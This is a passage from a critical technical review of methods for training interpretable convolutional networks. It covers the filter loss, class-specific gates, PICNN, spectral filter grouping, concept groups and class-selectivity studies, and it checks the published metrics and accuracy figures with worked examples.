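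Scoring a filter only on its best-matching part can also hide that it responds to several parts. A filter that fires on the head in 60% of photographs and on the torso in the other 40% scores 0.6, the same as one that fires on the head in 60% and matches no part in the rest. And because each filter is scored separately, a layer could have a perfect average even if every filter detected the head.

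The 0.5% threshold favours filters with one compact peak, which is what the loss rewards. A VGG-16 map has 196 cells, so the threshold keeps about one cell per photograph on average. A filter with one peak of similar strength in every photograph will have a small region in nearly all of them. An ordinary filter may fire over a wide area in a few photographs, and if most of the cells it keeps are there, it has no region to match in many of the others. The mask adds to this advantage, because Zhang and colleagues compute the score on masked maps.

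### Location instability

The second metric uses the position of the filter's peak, not the size or shape of its region. If a filter always detects the shoulder, for example, its peak should stay at about the same distance from the head. Zhang had used this metric in an earlier paper, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), to compare patterns on the 20 images where each pattern scored highest.

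For each photograph, Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from the filter's peak to a landmark, the centre of an annotated part, and divide it by the image's diagonal. The standard deviation of this distance over photographs is the filter's deviation for that landmark:

$$d_I = \frac{\|\mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{p}(\hat\mu)\|}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}, \qquad D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\text{var}_I(d_I)}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the landmark, $\mathbf{p}(\hat\mu)$ is the centre of the peak's receptive field, and $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height. Location instability is the average of $D_{f,k}$ over all filters and over two or three landmarks, such as the head, neck and torso, and lower values are better. For example, a filter whose distances from the head are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 in three photographs has a deviation of 0.016, while one whose distances are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45 has a deviation of 0.163.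 For each filter and landmark, the calculation uses only the 100 photographs with the strongest activations.

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues argue that this metric is more robust than the overlap score. Methods for tracing an activation back to the image estimate the size of its region only roughly, which affects the overlap score but not the position of the peak. A filter can also do well on this metric by following a part that has no name. They concede that the metric assumes a fairly rigid body. The distance between a snake's head and tail changes whenever the snake moves, so using those landmarks would make even a perfect filter look unstable.

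A more basic problem is that the papers don't give a score for an uninformative filter. As a rough estimate, a peak equally likely to be anywhere in a square image would have a deviation of about 0.10 for a landmark fixed at the centre and 0.20 for one fixed at a corner. Ordinary networks score about 0.14 on Pascal VOC Part, which is in the range for random peaks, and part-trained ones score about 0.09. But a peak that was always in the middle of the photograph could also have a low score without following any part, because the positive photographs are cropped to the animal and the distance from the middle to the head may not vary much.

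### How much of the improvement comes from the loss?

The part-trained networks differ from the ordinary ones in three ways: they have an additional convolutional layer, the mask and the filter loss. The main comparisons in the 2018 conference paper use ordinary networks without the additional layer, but the journal version's two control networks help to separate the effects on location instability. The control with the mask but no filter loss has the additional layer too. These are the averages for single-class networks on Pascal VOC Part:

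| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary with extra layer | Mask without filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

In the top layer, the filter loss has almost no effect on instability, and slightly increases it for VGG-16. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the mask and the extra layer. The extra layer alone matters more on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011, where it lowered VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097. The part-trained network's instability was 0.076, so the extra layer alone achieved about two thirds of the total reduction.

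A mask centred on the peak can't move the peak, so the mask's effect probably comes from the layer below, which has masks too. Each filter in that layer passes on only one compact spot, so the top layer's filters can respond strongly only where several of those spots fall close together.

The results for the lower of the two modified layers, which receives unmasked input, fit this explanation. In that layer, the mask alone lowered VGG-16's instability on Pascal VOC Part only from 0.139 to 0.134, and adding the filter loss lowered it to 0.126. On the ILSVRC animals, the corresponding figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. Most of the reduction came from the loss, but the overall improvement was modest.

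Two further tests show more clearly that the loss changes the filters. One measures the share of a filter's activation before masking that falls inside the diamond the mask would keep. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic purity, though it measures only how concentrated the activation is. On Pascal VOC Part, the filter loss raised it from 0.370 to 0.566 for VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 for VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 for VGG-S. Activation spread evenly over a VGG-16 map would score about 0.13, the diamond's share of the cells. Even so, 43% of the activation in the part-trained VGG-16 still falls outside the diamond, and the published images of masked filters don't show it.

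The other test compares a filter's peak activation on its own class with its peak on other classes. In six-class VGG-16 networks with logistic outputs, the filter loss raised the ratio of the average peaks from about 3 (40.5 to 12.9) to about 12 (948.9 to 81.5). With softmax, the loss raised the ratio from about 11 to 21. The effect was smaller for VGG-S with logistic outputs, where the ratio rose from 2.3 to 3.1. The loss therefore makes filters more specific to a class, though how much depends on the network.

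Neither the conference paper nor the journal version reports part interpretability for an ordinary network with an extra layer or for one with only the mask. The rise from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 therefore combines the effects of the extra layer, the mask and the loss. Given the results for location instability, it would be unwise to credit most of the rise to the loss.

### Which parts the filters detect

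Both papers report that the filters usually detect animals' heads. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the head is the most distinctive part of most animals. For the journal version, they also labeled by hand the part each filter detects in networks trained on each VOC animal, and the pattern is less consistent in those counts.

Of the cat filters, 55.8% detected eyes, 32.7% the nose and mouth, and 1.9% ears, so about 90% were on the head. For cows the total for parts of the head was 56%, and for dogs it was 33%. Only 19.2% of the bird filters detected the head, against 36.5% for the torso and 21.2% for the neck. For horses, 75% detected the torso. (The printed table lists three figures under "horse" that must belong to "sheep", because only then do both columns add up to 100%.)

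The percentages are all multiples of 1/52, allowing for rounding, so Zhang and colleagues probably labelled 52 filters per animal. If so, 29 of the 52 cat filters detected eyes. We would expect such repetition from a loss that treats each filter separately, and neither metric penalises it. In each column, the named parts also account for every filter. Either every filter had a clear meaning or the labellers had to choose the closest part. The second seems more likely, because Zhang and colleagues say most part-trained filters may detect regions without a name.

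Shen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the picture a layer's filters cover between them. Their "diversity" score is the share of pixels that lie in the regions of at least 20% of the filters. Their "inconsistency" score is the entropy of how a filter's region is divided among the annotated parts and the background. A filter whose region is always on the head scores 0, and one whose region is split evenly between the head and torso scores 1 bit. This score detects filters that mix parts, a problem that is hidden when each filter is scored only on its best-matching part.

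At equal diversity, Shen and colleagues' networks with grouped filters were more consistent than those trained with the template loss. The template-loss networks sometimes couldn't reach high diversity because their regions were too small. Ordinary networks were about as inconsistent as feature maps shuffled at random between images, which agrees with the estimate above for random peaks. However, the diversity score favors the grouped filters. If a layer's filters were split equally among ten separate parts, its diversity would be 0, because no pixel would reach the 20% threshold. Shen and colleagues used five groups for most single-class networks, and five equal groups would just reach the threshold.

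### Accuracy

Single-class accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in all twelve comparisons, while multi-class accuracy rose in all eight. The table shows the results for Pascal VOC Part. The mask-only column comes from the journal version, which gives one such figure per architecture, apparently for this dataset.

| Network | Single-class, ordinary | Single-class, mask only | Single-class, part-trained | Six-class softmax, ordinary | Six-class softmax, part-trained |
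|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40% | 93.98% | 93.93% | – | – |
| VGG-M | 96.82% | 93.13% | 94.17% | 81.93% | 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 97.74% | 93.83% | 95.47% | 78.15% | 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 97.02% | 95.39% | 89.71% | 91.60% |

VGG-16's accuracy fell by 3.27 points, which more than tripled its error rate, from 1.34% to 4.61%. About half of that drop came with the mask and the extra layer, before the filter loss was added. For AlexNet, nearly all of the drop came at that stage, and VGG-M and VGG-S were more accurate with the filter loss than with the mask alone. The mask discards most of every feature map, so it's not surprising that it lowers accuracy.

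Zhang and colleagues suggest that multi-class accuracy rises because clearer filters early in training make later learning easier, but they don't test this. The extra layer could also be part of the reason, and they give no accuracy for an ordinary network with that layer. Some of the ordinary networks also look weak. With logistic outputs on the thirty ILSVRC animals, the ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73% and the part-trained one 97.99%. These figures average the thirty yes-or-no answers for each photograph. If that is a plain average, a network that always answered "no" would score 96.67%, since 29 of the 30 answers should be "no". The ordinary network scored barely higher than that, so the part-trained network's better score is weak evidence that the filter loss improves accuracy.

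Individual filters did become better classifiers. Zhang and colleagues took one filter at a time, classified a photograph as a bird if the filter's peak exceeded a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Average accuracy across all filters rose from 68.7% to 75.1% for AlexNet, from 69.9% to 80.2% for VGG-M and from 72.1% to 82.4% for VGG-16. This is useful evidence because compact peaks don't in themselves raise a filter's score on this test, although the gains again combine the effects of the extra layer, the mask and the loss.

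The part-trained networks were also easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The average distortion needed fell by 20% for VGG-M, 13% for VGG-S and 4% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the part-trained networks ignoring textures, which is plausible because an attacker has less to change when a network relies on fewer kinds of evidence.

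Shen and colleagues tested the template loss on two networks with skip connections, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, as a comparison for their own method. Zhang and colleagues had left such networks out. On single VOC animals, accuracy fell from 97.77% to 93.30% for ResNet-18 and from 98.29% to 96.55% for DenseNet-121. The loss can therefore be used on a residual network, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy more than that of any of the original four networks. Shen and colleagues' own grouped filters lowered it less, to 96.90%. This is not an independent replication, because Zhang is the paper's corresponding author, and its VGG-16 figures for the template loss on VOC and CUB200-2011 are the same as those in the 2018 paper.

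### Can people tell what a filter detects?

None of these metrics tests whether a person who looks at a filter's images can predict what else will activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such a test on 767 units from nine image classifiers. The classifiers were ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers, none trained with the filter loss.

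Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to decide which of two new photographs activated it more. People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse when the examples were synthetic images. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, an architecture from almost a decade earlier, when the examples were photographs.

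The 80% applies to the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs were also among the most extreme for that unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People had understood the units' strongest responses but not their general behaviour. This is also a reason for caution about location instability, because that measure uses only the 100 photographs that activate a filter most.

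Zimmermann and colleagues also found that units with concentrated activation were not reliably easier for people to understand. They compared each unit's human score with the local contrast of its feature maps, expecting a feature confined to one place in the image to be easier to spot, but the rank correlations ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional networks. This gives reason to doubt that a filter is interpretable just because it has one compact peak. Part-trained filters might still do better, because their activation is probably more concentrated than that of most units in the test, and local contrast is not the same as having a single peak.

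## Training filters to serve one class or one group

The filter loss trains each filter to detect one compact part of one class. Two other training methods also link each filter to a class but do not specify what it detects. Another two sort filters into groups and train the filters in each group to share a pattern, which may occur in several classes.

### A gate between filters and classes

In an ordinary network, each filter responds to several classes and each class depends on several filters. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, call this filter-class entanglement. To reduce it, they train the network together with a table of gates $G$, which has one row per class and one column for each of the $N$ filters in the top convolutional layer. The entry $G_{cn}$, between 0 and 1, sets how much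 of filter $n$'s output gets through when the image belongs to class $c$.

During training, the network processes images in two ways. The standard pass ignores the gates. The gated pass multiplies each feature map by the gate for the image's true class. If a filter's gates are 1 for cats, 0.3 for dogs and 0 for cars, a peak of 10 stays at 10 on a cat photograph, falls to 3 on a dog and disappears on a car. Liang and colleagues minimise

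$$\text{CE}(y,\tilde y) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\tilde y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\|G\|_1, g)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), $\tilde y$ is the prediction from the standard pass and $\tilde y^G$ the prediction from the gated pass. The last term is zero until the sum of all the gates, $\|G\|_1$, exceeds a limit $g$, and then it grows. The largest gate in each column is always 1, so every filter serves at least one class and the sum can't be less than $N$.

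Liang and colleagues first required each filter to serve exactly one class. They relaxed this requirement because classes often share high-level features, and because gradient descent can't easily choose between gate values of 0 and 1. They also found that alternating the standard and gated passes worked better than combining them. Closed gates block most of the gradient in the gated pass, so the standard pass would dominate if the two were combined. For the smallest network, they used the gates in one of every three epochs (full runs through the training data).

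After training, the network runs without the gates, so any class-specificity measured then comes from the filters themselves. This is an advantage over the mask that comes with the filter loss.

| Dataset | Network | Classes | Filters | Ordinary accuracy | Gated accuracy | Sum of gates per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% | 1.0 |
| Pascal VOC animals | ResNet-152 | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% | 1.2 |
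| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, each filter ended up with essentially one class. On ImageNet, the gates of all 512 filters add up to only about 820, so the average class has less than one fully open gate. Liang and colleagues describe the accuracy of their networks as comparable to or slightly better than that of ordinary ones, but their ImageNet network was almost two percentage points less accurate.

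To measure class-specificity, they estimate the mutual information between a filter's average activation and whether the image belongs to a given class. They take each filter's highest value across the classes and average these values over the filters. On CIFAR-10, adding gates raised the score from 0.112 to 0.160. With ten equally common classes, the maximum is 0.325 (using natural logarithms), so the gated filters reached about half the maximum and the ordinary ones about a third. The published ImageNet scores, 0.63 with gates and 0.55 without, can't follow the same definition, because with a thousand classes the maximum is below 0.01.

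A removal test gives more direct evidence. Liang and colleagues removed every filter whose gate for "plane" exceeded 0.5, and the gated network could no longer recognise planes. The ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters with the highest average activation on planes. In further networks, they fixed the gates by hand, giving each CIFAR-10 class six filters of its own and letting all classes share four others. In these networks, the weights of the filters that different classes activated most were about half as similar as in ordinary training.

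### Sampling the assignments

*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gates with probabilities. Entry $p_{cn}$ of its table $P$ is the probability that filter $n$ belongs to the group for class $c$. For each training image of class $c$, the network randomly switches filters on or off, independently keeping each filter $n$ on with probability $p_{cn}$. If two filters have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for the cat class, the first is on for about nine in ten cat photographs and the second for about one in ten.

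The same classifier then makes two predictions, $y_1$ from all the filters and $y_2$ from the selected ones, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(y, y_1) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(y, y_2)$$

with $\lambda = 2$ by default.

A random draw has no useful gradient, since its outcome is either 0 or 1 and a tiny change in the probability usually doesn't change it. Guo and colleagues therefore write the outcome as $z_n = p_{cn} + \eta_n$, where $\eta_n$ is the number that brings the sum to the drawn value, and treat $\eta_n$ as a constant. If $p_{cn}$ is 0.7 and the filter wins the draw, $\eta_n$ is 0.3. The gradient for $z_n$ then passes unchanged to $p_{cn}$. They prefer this to Gumbel-Softmax, a common alternative, partly because Gumbel-Softmax gives biased estimates, but their own method is also biased in general. The true effect of raising $p_{cn}$ depends on the difference in loss between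 having the filter on and off, while the method uses the slope of the loss at whichever setting the network drew.

Selecting the group by the true label can also reveal that label to the classifier. Suppose the cat group contains filters 1 to 10 and the dog group contains filters 11 to 20. The classifier can then predict "cat" whenever filters 1 to 10 are on, without using what they detected. When Guo and colleagues trained a network this way, the second loss quickly fell to zero. They now draw a provisional label from the network's first prediction and use it to select the group. Liang and colleagues select their gates by the true label, so the classifier could use the same shortcut in the gated pass. The shortcut can't explain the results of their removal test, though, because the network has no gates by then.

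The provisional label doesn't eliminate the shortcut entirely, and the method may partly depend on it. The loss as written has no term that limits the size of a group, so setting every probability in the table to 1 would make the two predictions identical. A smaller cat group is worthwhile because switching off evidence for dogs makes "cat" more probable, which lowers the loss whenever the first prediction was right.

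Guo and colleagues test the groups by classifying with only the filters in a class's group, and again with all the others. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Training | All filters | Only the class's group | All except the class's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| | PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Ordinary | 75.5% | 3.9% | 75.3% |
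| | PICNN | 72.4% | 70.7% | 13.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| | PICNN | 55.5% | 51.4% | 8.2% |

The drop to 33.3% shows that the trained network depends on the groups. The comparison with ordinary training is less informative, because Guo and colleagues used randomly chosen groups of filters for the ordinary network. A fairer baseline would use the filters each class depends on most. In the ordinary scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, twenty well-chosen filters recognised ski resorts almost as well as the whole layer.

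Accuracy with only the class's group is also weak evidence by itself. When Guo and colleagues replaced their sampling method with Gumbel-Softmax, this accuracy hardly changed, at 94.6%, but accuracy without the group was 91.0%. In that network, the group was sufficient but hardly necessary, because the other filters carried nearly the same information.

Across Guo and colleagues' experiments on nine convolutional architectures and a vision transformer, accuracy with all filters rose in 13 comparisons, stayed level in one and fell in ten. Most of the changes were under one point. The two largest falls, 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on TinyImageNet, came on the datasets with the most classes. A shortage of filters may not explain these falls, since the team reports using 12.8 filters per class, and the TinyImageNet layer had 2,560 filters if they kept to that ratio.

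They also re-ran the gate method on CIFAR-10 and got 83.0% accuracy with ResNet-18, whereas Liang and colleagues had reported 91.92% with the much smaller ResNet-20. In the re-run, the gated filters were less informative about classes than ordinary ones (0.132 against 0.191), the reverse of the original result. The re-run was probably poorly tuned, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

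### Regrouping filters by spectral clustering

The grouping loss of Shen and colleagues uses the similarity $s_{ij}$ between filters $i$ and $j$, which is their correlation plus 1. Let $W_k$ be the sum of $s_{ij}$ for every $i$ and $j$ in group $k$, and $T_k$ the sum for every $i$ in the group and every $j$ in the layer. With $K$ groups, the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{W_k}{T_k}$$

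Nobody assigns the filters to groups in advance, so training has to find both the weights and the grouping.

Suppose two filters follow a bird's head and two follow its torso. The correlation is 0.8 within each pair, so $s = 1.8$, and 0 across the pairs, so $s = 1$. Each filter's similarity to itself is 2. If the filters are grouped by part, each fraction is 7.6/11.6 and the loss is −1.31. If each group contains one head filter and one torso filter, each fraction is 6/11.6 and the loss is −1.03. Regrouping the filters by part therefore lowers the loss without any change to the weights.

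With the weights fixed, the best grouping is the one that cuts the least similarity between groups, relative to each group's total. This is a known problem, the normalised cut:

$$\text{Loss} + K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{T_k - W_k}{T_k}$$

where $T_k - W_k$ is the similarity between group $k$ and the filters outside it.

Finding the exact optimum is impractical for hundreds of filters. Spectral clustering approximates it by computing a few eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, using their entries as coordinates for each filter, and grouping filters that lie close together. Shen and colleagues start from a network already trained on the task in the ordinary way. They regroup the filters after every pass through the training data and hold the groups fixed while updating the weights.

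The number of groups still has to be chosen. The experiments usually used five, but used sixteen for photographs of faces and for networks that recognise all six VOC animals. On the faces, sixteen groups produced more detailed patterns than eight.

The grouping loss makes no use of class labels, so a group could follow heads of every species. For networks with several classes, Shen and colleagues add a second loss. They record the average activation of every group on each image and list these as a vector $z$. The product $z^{(p)} \cdot z^{(q)}$ is large when images $p$ and $q$ strongly activate the same groups. The loss is

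$$L^{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{p,q \in \mathbf{I}_c} z^{(p)} \cdot z^{(q)}}{\sum_{p \in \mathbf{I}_c,\, q \in \mathbf{I}} z^{(p)} \cdot z^{(q)}}$$

where $\mathbf{I}_c$ contains the images of class $c$ and $\mathbf{I}$ contains all of them. Lowering it makes images of one class activate similar groups, and images of different classes activate different ones. Guo and colleagues describe these filters as trained without regard to class, which is true of the grouping loss but not of this second term.

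The loss in accuracy is mostly small. For single VOC animals, accuracy fell from 97.88% to 97.30% with ResNet-50 and from 98.66% to 97.12% with VGG-16. With all six animals, VGG-16 fell from 89.71% to 87.51%, while DenseNet-121 rose from 91.28% to 91.75%. Shen and colleagues did not attempt many classes, because each class would then get very few filters.

### Groups fixed before training

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) divide the filters of every convolutional layer into groups of equal size before training and keep those groups fixed. The three loss terms they add need no labels of any kind.

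The first term makes filters in a group active in the same places. A sigmoid function turns each feature map into a grid $\psi$ of numbers between 0 and 1, which Varshneya and colleagues read as the probability that the filter is active at each position. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the sums of the entries in two grids, and $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between matching cells, the distance between the grids is

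$$D = \frac{2d}{m_1+m_2+d}$$

When the grids contain only zeros and ones, this distance equals one minus the intersection over union. If one filter is active in 10 cells, another in 8, and they share 6, they differ in 6 cells and the distance is 12/24, or 0.5. Their intersection over union is 6/12, so one minus it is also 0.5.

The second term is the average distance of a filter's activity from the centre of that activity, so it favours a single connected area. The filter loss has a similar aim, but this term fixes no shape and removes nothing from the feature map. The third term replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. It takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each group and adds up the results, which tends to shrink unimportant groups as a whole and leave a few strong ones. Varshneya and colleagues hope this will prevent several groups from learning the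 same concept, though the term doesn't compare the groups' concepts.

They first tested the method on artificial images, each containing two shapes. Each shape was a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green, which gives 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. The network was trained only to detect whether a square was present. Its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 concepts with ordinary weight decay and for 14 with all three new terms, including colours and combinations that the task did not require. When the labels specified both shapes and colours, ordinary training recovered the concepts just as well.

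On photographs, they used Network Dissection to count the distinct concepts that each layer detects, then added up the counts:

| Training data | Network | Ordinary | Three new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | AlexNet | 130 | 185 |
| Places365 (scenes) | VGG-16 | 315 | 332 |
| ImageNet (objects) | AlexNet | 136 | 141 |
| ImageNet (objects) | VGG-16 | 259 | 266 |

Only the first increase is large, and most of it has little to do with shared activity. Replacing weight decay with the new penalty by itself raised the count from 130 to 173. The ordinary networks were public models that other people had trained, so other differences in training could account for some of the smaller changes.

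More importantly, the count doesn't test the main claim. A layer could detect more concepts even if the filters within each group had nothing in common. Varshneya and colleagues do match whole groups to concepts, but they chose the threshold by hand and give no comparison with ordinary training. Their own figures show accuracy on ImageNet falling by 1.2 percentage points for both AlexNet and VGG-16, although they say the loss is under one point in every case.

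### One class is not one part

Consider four invented filters and the patterns that activate them:

| Filter | Cat's head | Cat's legs | Dog's head | Dog's legs | One class? | One part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | | | | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | | | yes | no |
| C | yes | | yes | | no | yes |
| D | yes | | | yes | no | no |

The filter loss is designed to produce filter A. Either A or B, the original example of a mixed filter, would count as a success under the gates and PICNN, because neither method has a term for where in the image a filter fires. Either A or C would count as a success under concept groups and Shen and colleagues' grouping loss, although Shen and colleagues' extra loss for several classes discourages C. D is the only filter that fails under every method.

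Class-specific filters can represent parts, as filter A does, so Shen and colleagues go too far when they object that such filters can't represent finer patterns. But class-specific training doesn't favour A over B, and one result from Liang and colleagues suggests that their filters became more like B. They compared the area where a single filter activates with the area of the whole animal. For cats, the average intersection over union rose from 0.38 in the ordinary network to 0.47 in the gated one. A filter that detected only heads would overlap poorly with a whole cat, so the improvement suggests that gated filters cover more of the animal, or less of the background. This helps locate cats, but it doesn't help identify which features of a cat the network uses.

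A filter that detects heads in general, such as filter C, is easy to name, but we can't tell from a strong activation which class it supports. That depends on the layers above. A class-specific filter would make the link between activation and class much easier to follow.

### Do networks need class-specific filters?

Some experiments on ordinary networks suggest that class-specific filters are unnecessary, and that training for them could do harm. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues measured a filter's class selectivity as

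$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's average activation on its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A filter that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

To test whether selective filters mattered more, they then removed filters one at a time, by setting their output to zero, and recorded how much the network's loss increased on test images. In a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity and the increase in loss were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. In a 50-layer residual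 network trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, made filters less selective but increased the information they carried about classes. Both can happen because a filter that activates at different levels for many classes is informative without being selective.

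However, removal tests on a finished network have limits. If several filters detect the same thing, removing one does little damage even if the network needs what they detect. Overall loss can also hide damage to a few classes, the pattern Zhou and colleagues found when they removed single units. And a removal test can't show whether the network would have learned equally well without selective filters.

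Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this last question by changing the training. They averaged the selectivity index over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, and added the result to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}(y,\tilde y) - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

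For ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to its ordinary level when selectivity reached 0.12, and fell further when selectivity dropped below 0.10. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In a network similar to VGG-16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

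Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting Leavitt and Morcos tried. On TinyImageNet, accuracy had fallen to about 25% by $\alpha = 5$. They checked whether the extra term had lowered accuracy by making many filters permanently inactive. Many filters had become inactive in ResNet-20, but changing the activation function to keep every filter active did not restore the lost accuracy.

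### Did the two sides test the same thing?

Results from class-specific training appear to contradict these findings. Liang and colleagues used the same architecture and data, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. PICNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also about the same as that of ordinary training.

Part of the disagreement comes from which layers were changed. The gates and PICNN act on the top convolutional layer, whereas Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every layer except the output. Early layers detect edges and textures that many classes need, so forcing them to specialise should be especially harmful. In an appendix, Leavitt and Morcos restricted the change to the last three layers. Discouraging selectivity there raised accuracy on TinyImageNet by less than half a point, a much smaller gain than before, and lowered it on CIFAR-10. So selectivity seems to matter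 more in late layers than in early ones. But encouraging it in those three layers still caused an immediate drop in accuracy on both datasets, so the choice of layer doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

To check whether selectivity had merely moved from single filters into combinations of filters, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most class-selective weighted combinations. Over the network as a whole, these combinations became less selective as the pressure against selectivity increased, but in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity barely changed. Class information was still available in those layers, but reading it required combining filters.

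The two sides also trained for different things. The selectivity index can be high even for a filter that serves many classes. With 200 classes, a filter that responds equally to 20 of them and ignores the rest scores 0.83. Raising the average index also doesn't spread the filters over the classes, so a whole layer could specialise in cats and leave other classes with no filters. The gates and PICNN avoid this because each class has to remain recognisable from its own filters. However, neither method directly penalises a filter for responding to other classes in the standard pass. Liang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured mutual information instead of the selectivity index, so it is unclear whether their networks became as selective as the ones in which Leavitt and Morcos saw accuracy fall.

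The results are more consistent when there are many classes. PICNN lost 6.4 points on TinyImageNet with ResNet-18, where Leavitt and Morcos gained two points by reducing selectivity. PICNN also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the gates lost accuracy on ImageNet. The results that show no loss come from datasets with ten classes or fewer, where a network benefits much less from sharing filters between classes. The evidence so far suggests that class-specific training has little effect on accuracy with a handful of classes, but lowers it by several points in some networks with a hundred or more.

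Morcos and colleagues warned that the class that activates a filter most is a poor guide to how removing the filter will affect an ordinary network. This warning applies less directly to networks trained to have class-specific filters. Removing the filters assigned to planes stopped the gated network from recognising planes. Class-specific training can therefore make a filter's label informative about its role, even where it makes the network less accurate.

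## A decision tree built from the filter weights behind each prediction

A filter may detect a bird's head, but how much the head counts in a prediction depends on the fully connected layers, and in a network like VGG-16 it changes from one photograph to the next. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) use a decision tree to summarise what those layers do. They take a network trained with the filter loss to recognise one class, such as birds. For each bird photograph, they compute how strongly every filter in the top convolutional layer moves the bird score, and they call this list of weights the rationale for the prediction. They then group photographs with similar rationales and give each group one shared rationale, its decision mode. The tree runs from a few general modes just below the root down to single photographs at the leaves.

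The motivating example for the decision tree is a network that recognises standing birds mainly by their heads and flying birds mainly by their wings. A single list of important filters for "bird" would not distinguish the two cases.

### Why the score is linear around one image

For a given image, each ReLU in the fully connected layers either leaves its input unchanged or sets it to zero. The layers therefore compute a series of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

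Take an invented network with one number each for a bird's head, wings and feet, and two hidden units:

$$u_1 = \max(\text{head} + \text{feet} - 4,\; 0), \qquad u_2 = \max(\text{head} + \text{wing} - 4,\; 0)$$

The bird score is $y = 2u_1 + 3u_2$. Suppose a perched bird has a head activation of 3, a wing activation of 0 and a feet activation of 2. The first unit outputs 1, the second is off and the score is 2. As long as the first unit stays on and the second stays off, the network is equivalent to $y = 2\cdot\text{head} + 2\cdot\text{feet} - 8$. A flying bird with activations of 3, 4 and 0 turns on only the second unit, so the network becomes $y = 3\cdot\text{head} + 3\cdot\text{wing} - 12$ and the score is 9. The weights that link filters to the score therefore differ between the two photographs, even though the network's parameters are the same.

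In general, if the top convolutional layer has $D$ feature maps of $L$ by $L$ cells, the score for one image is

$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\, x^{(h,w,d)} + b$$

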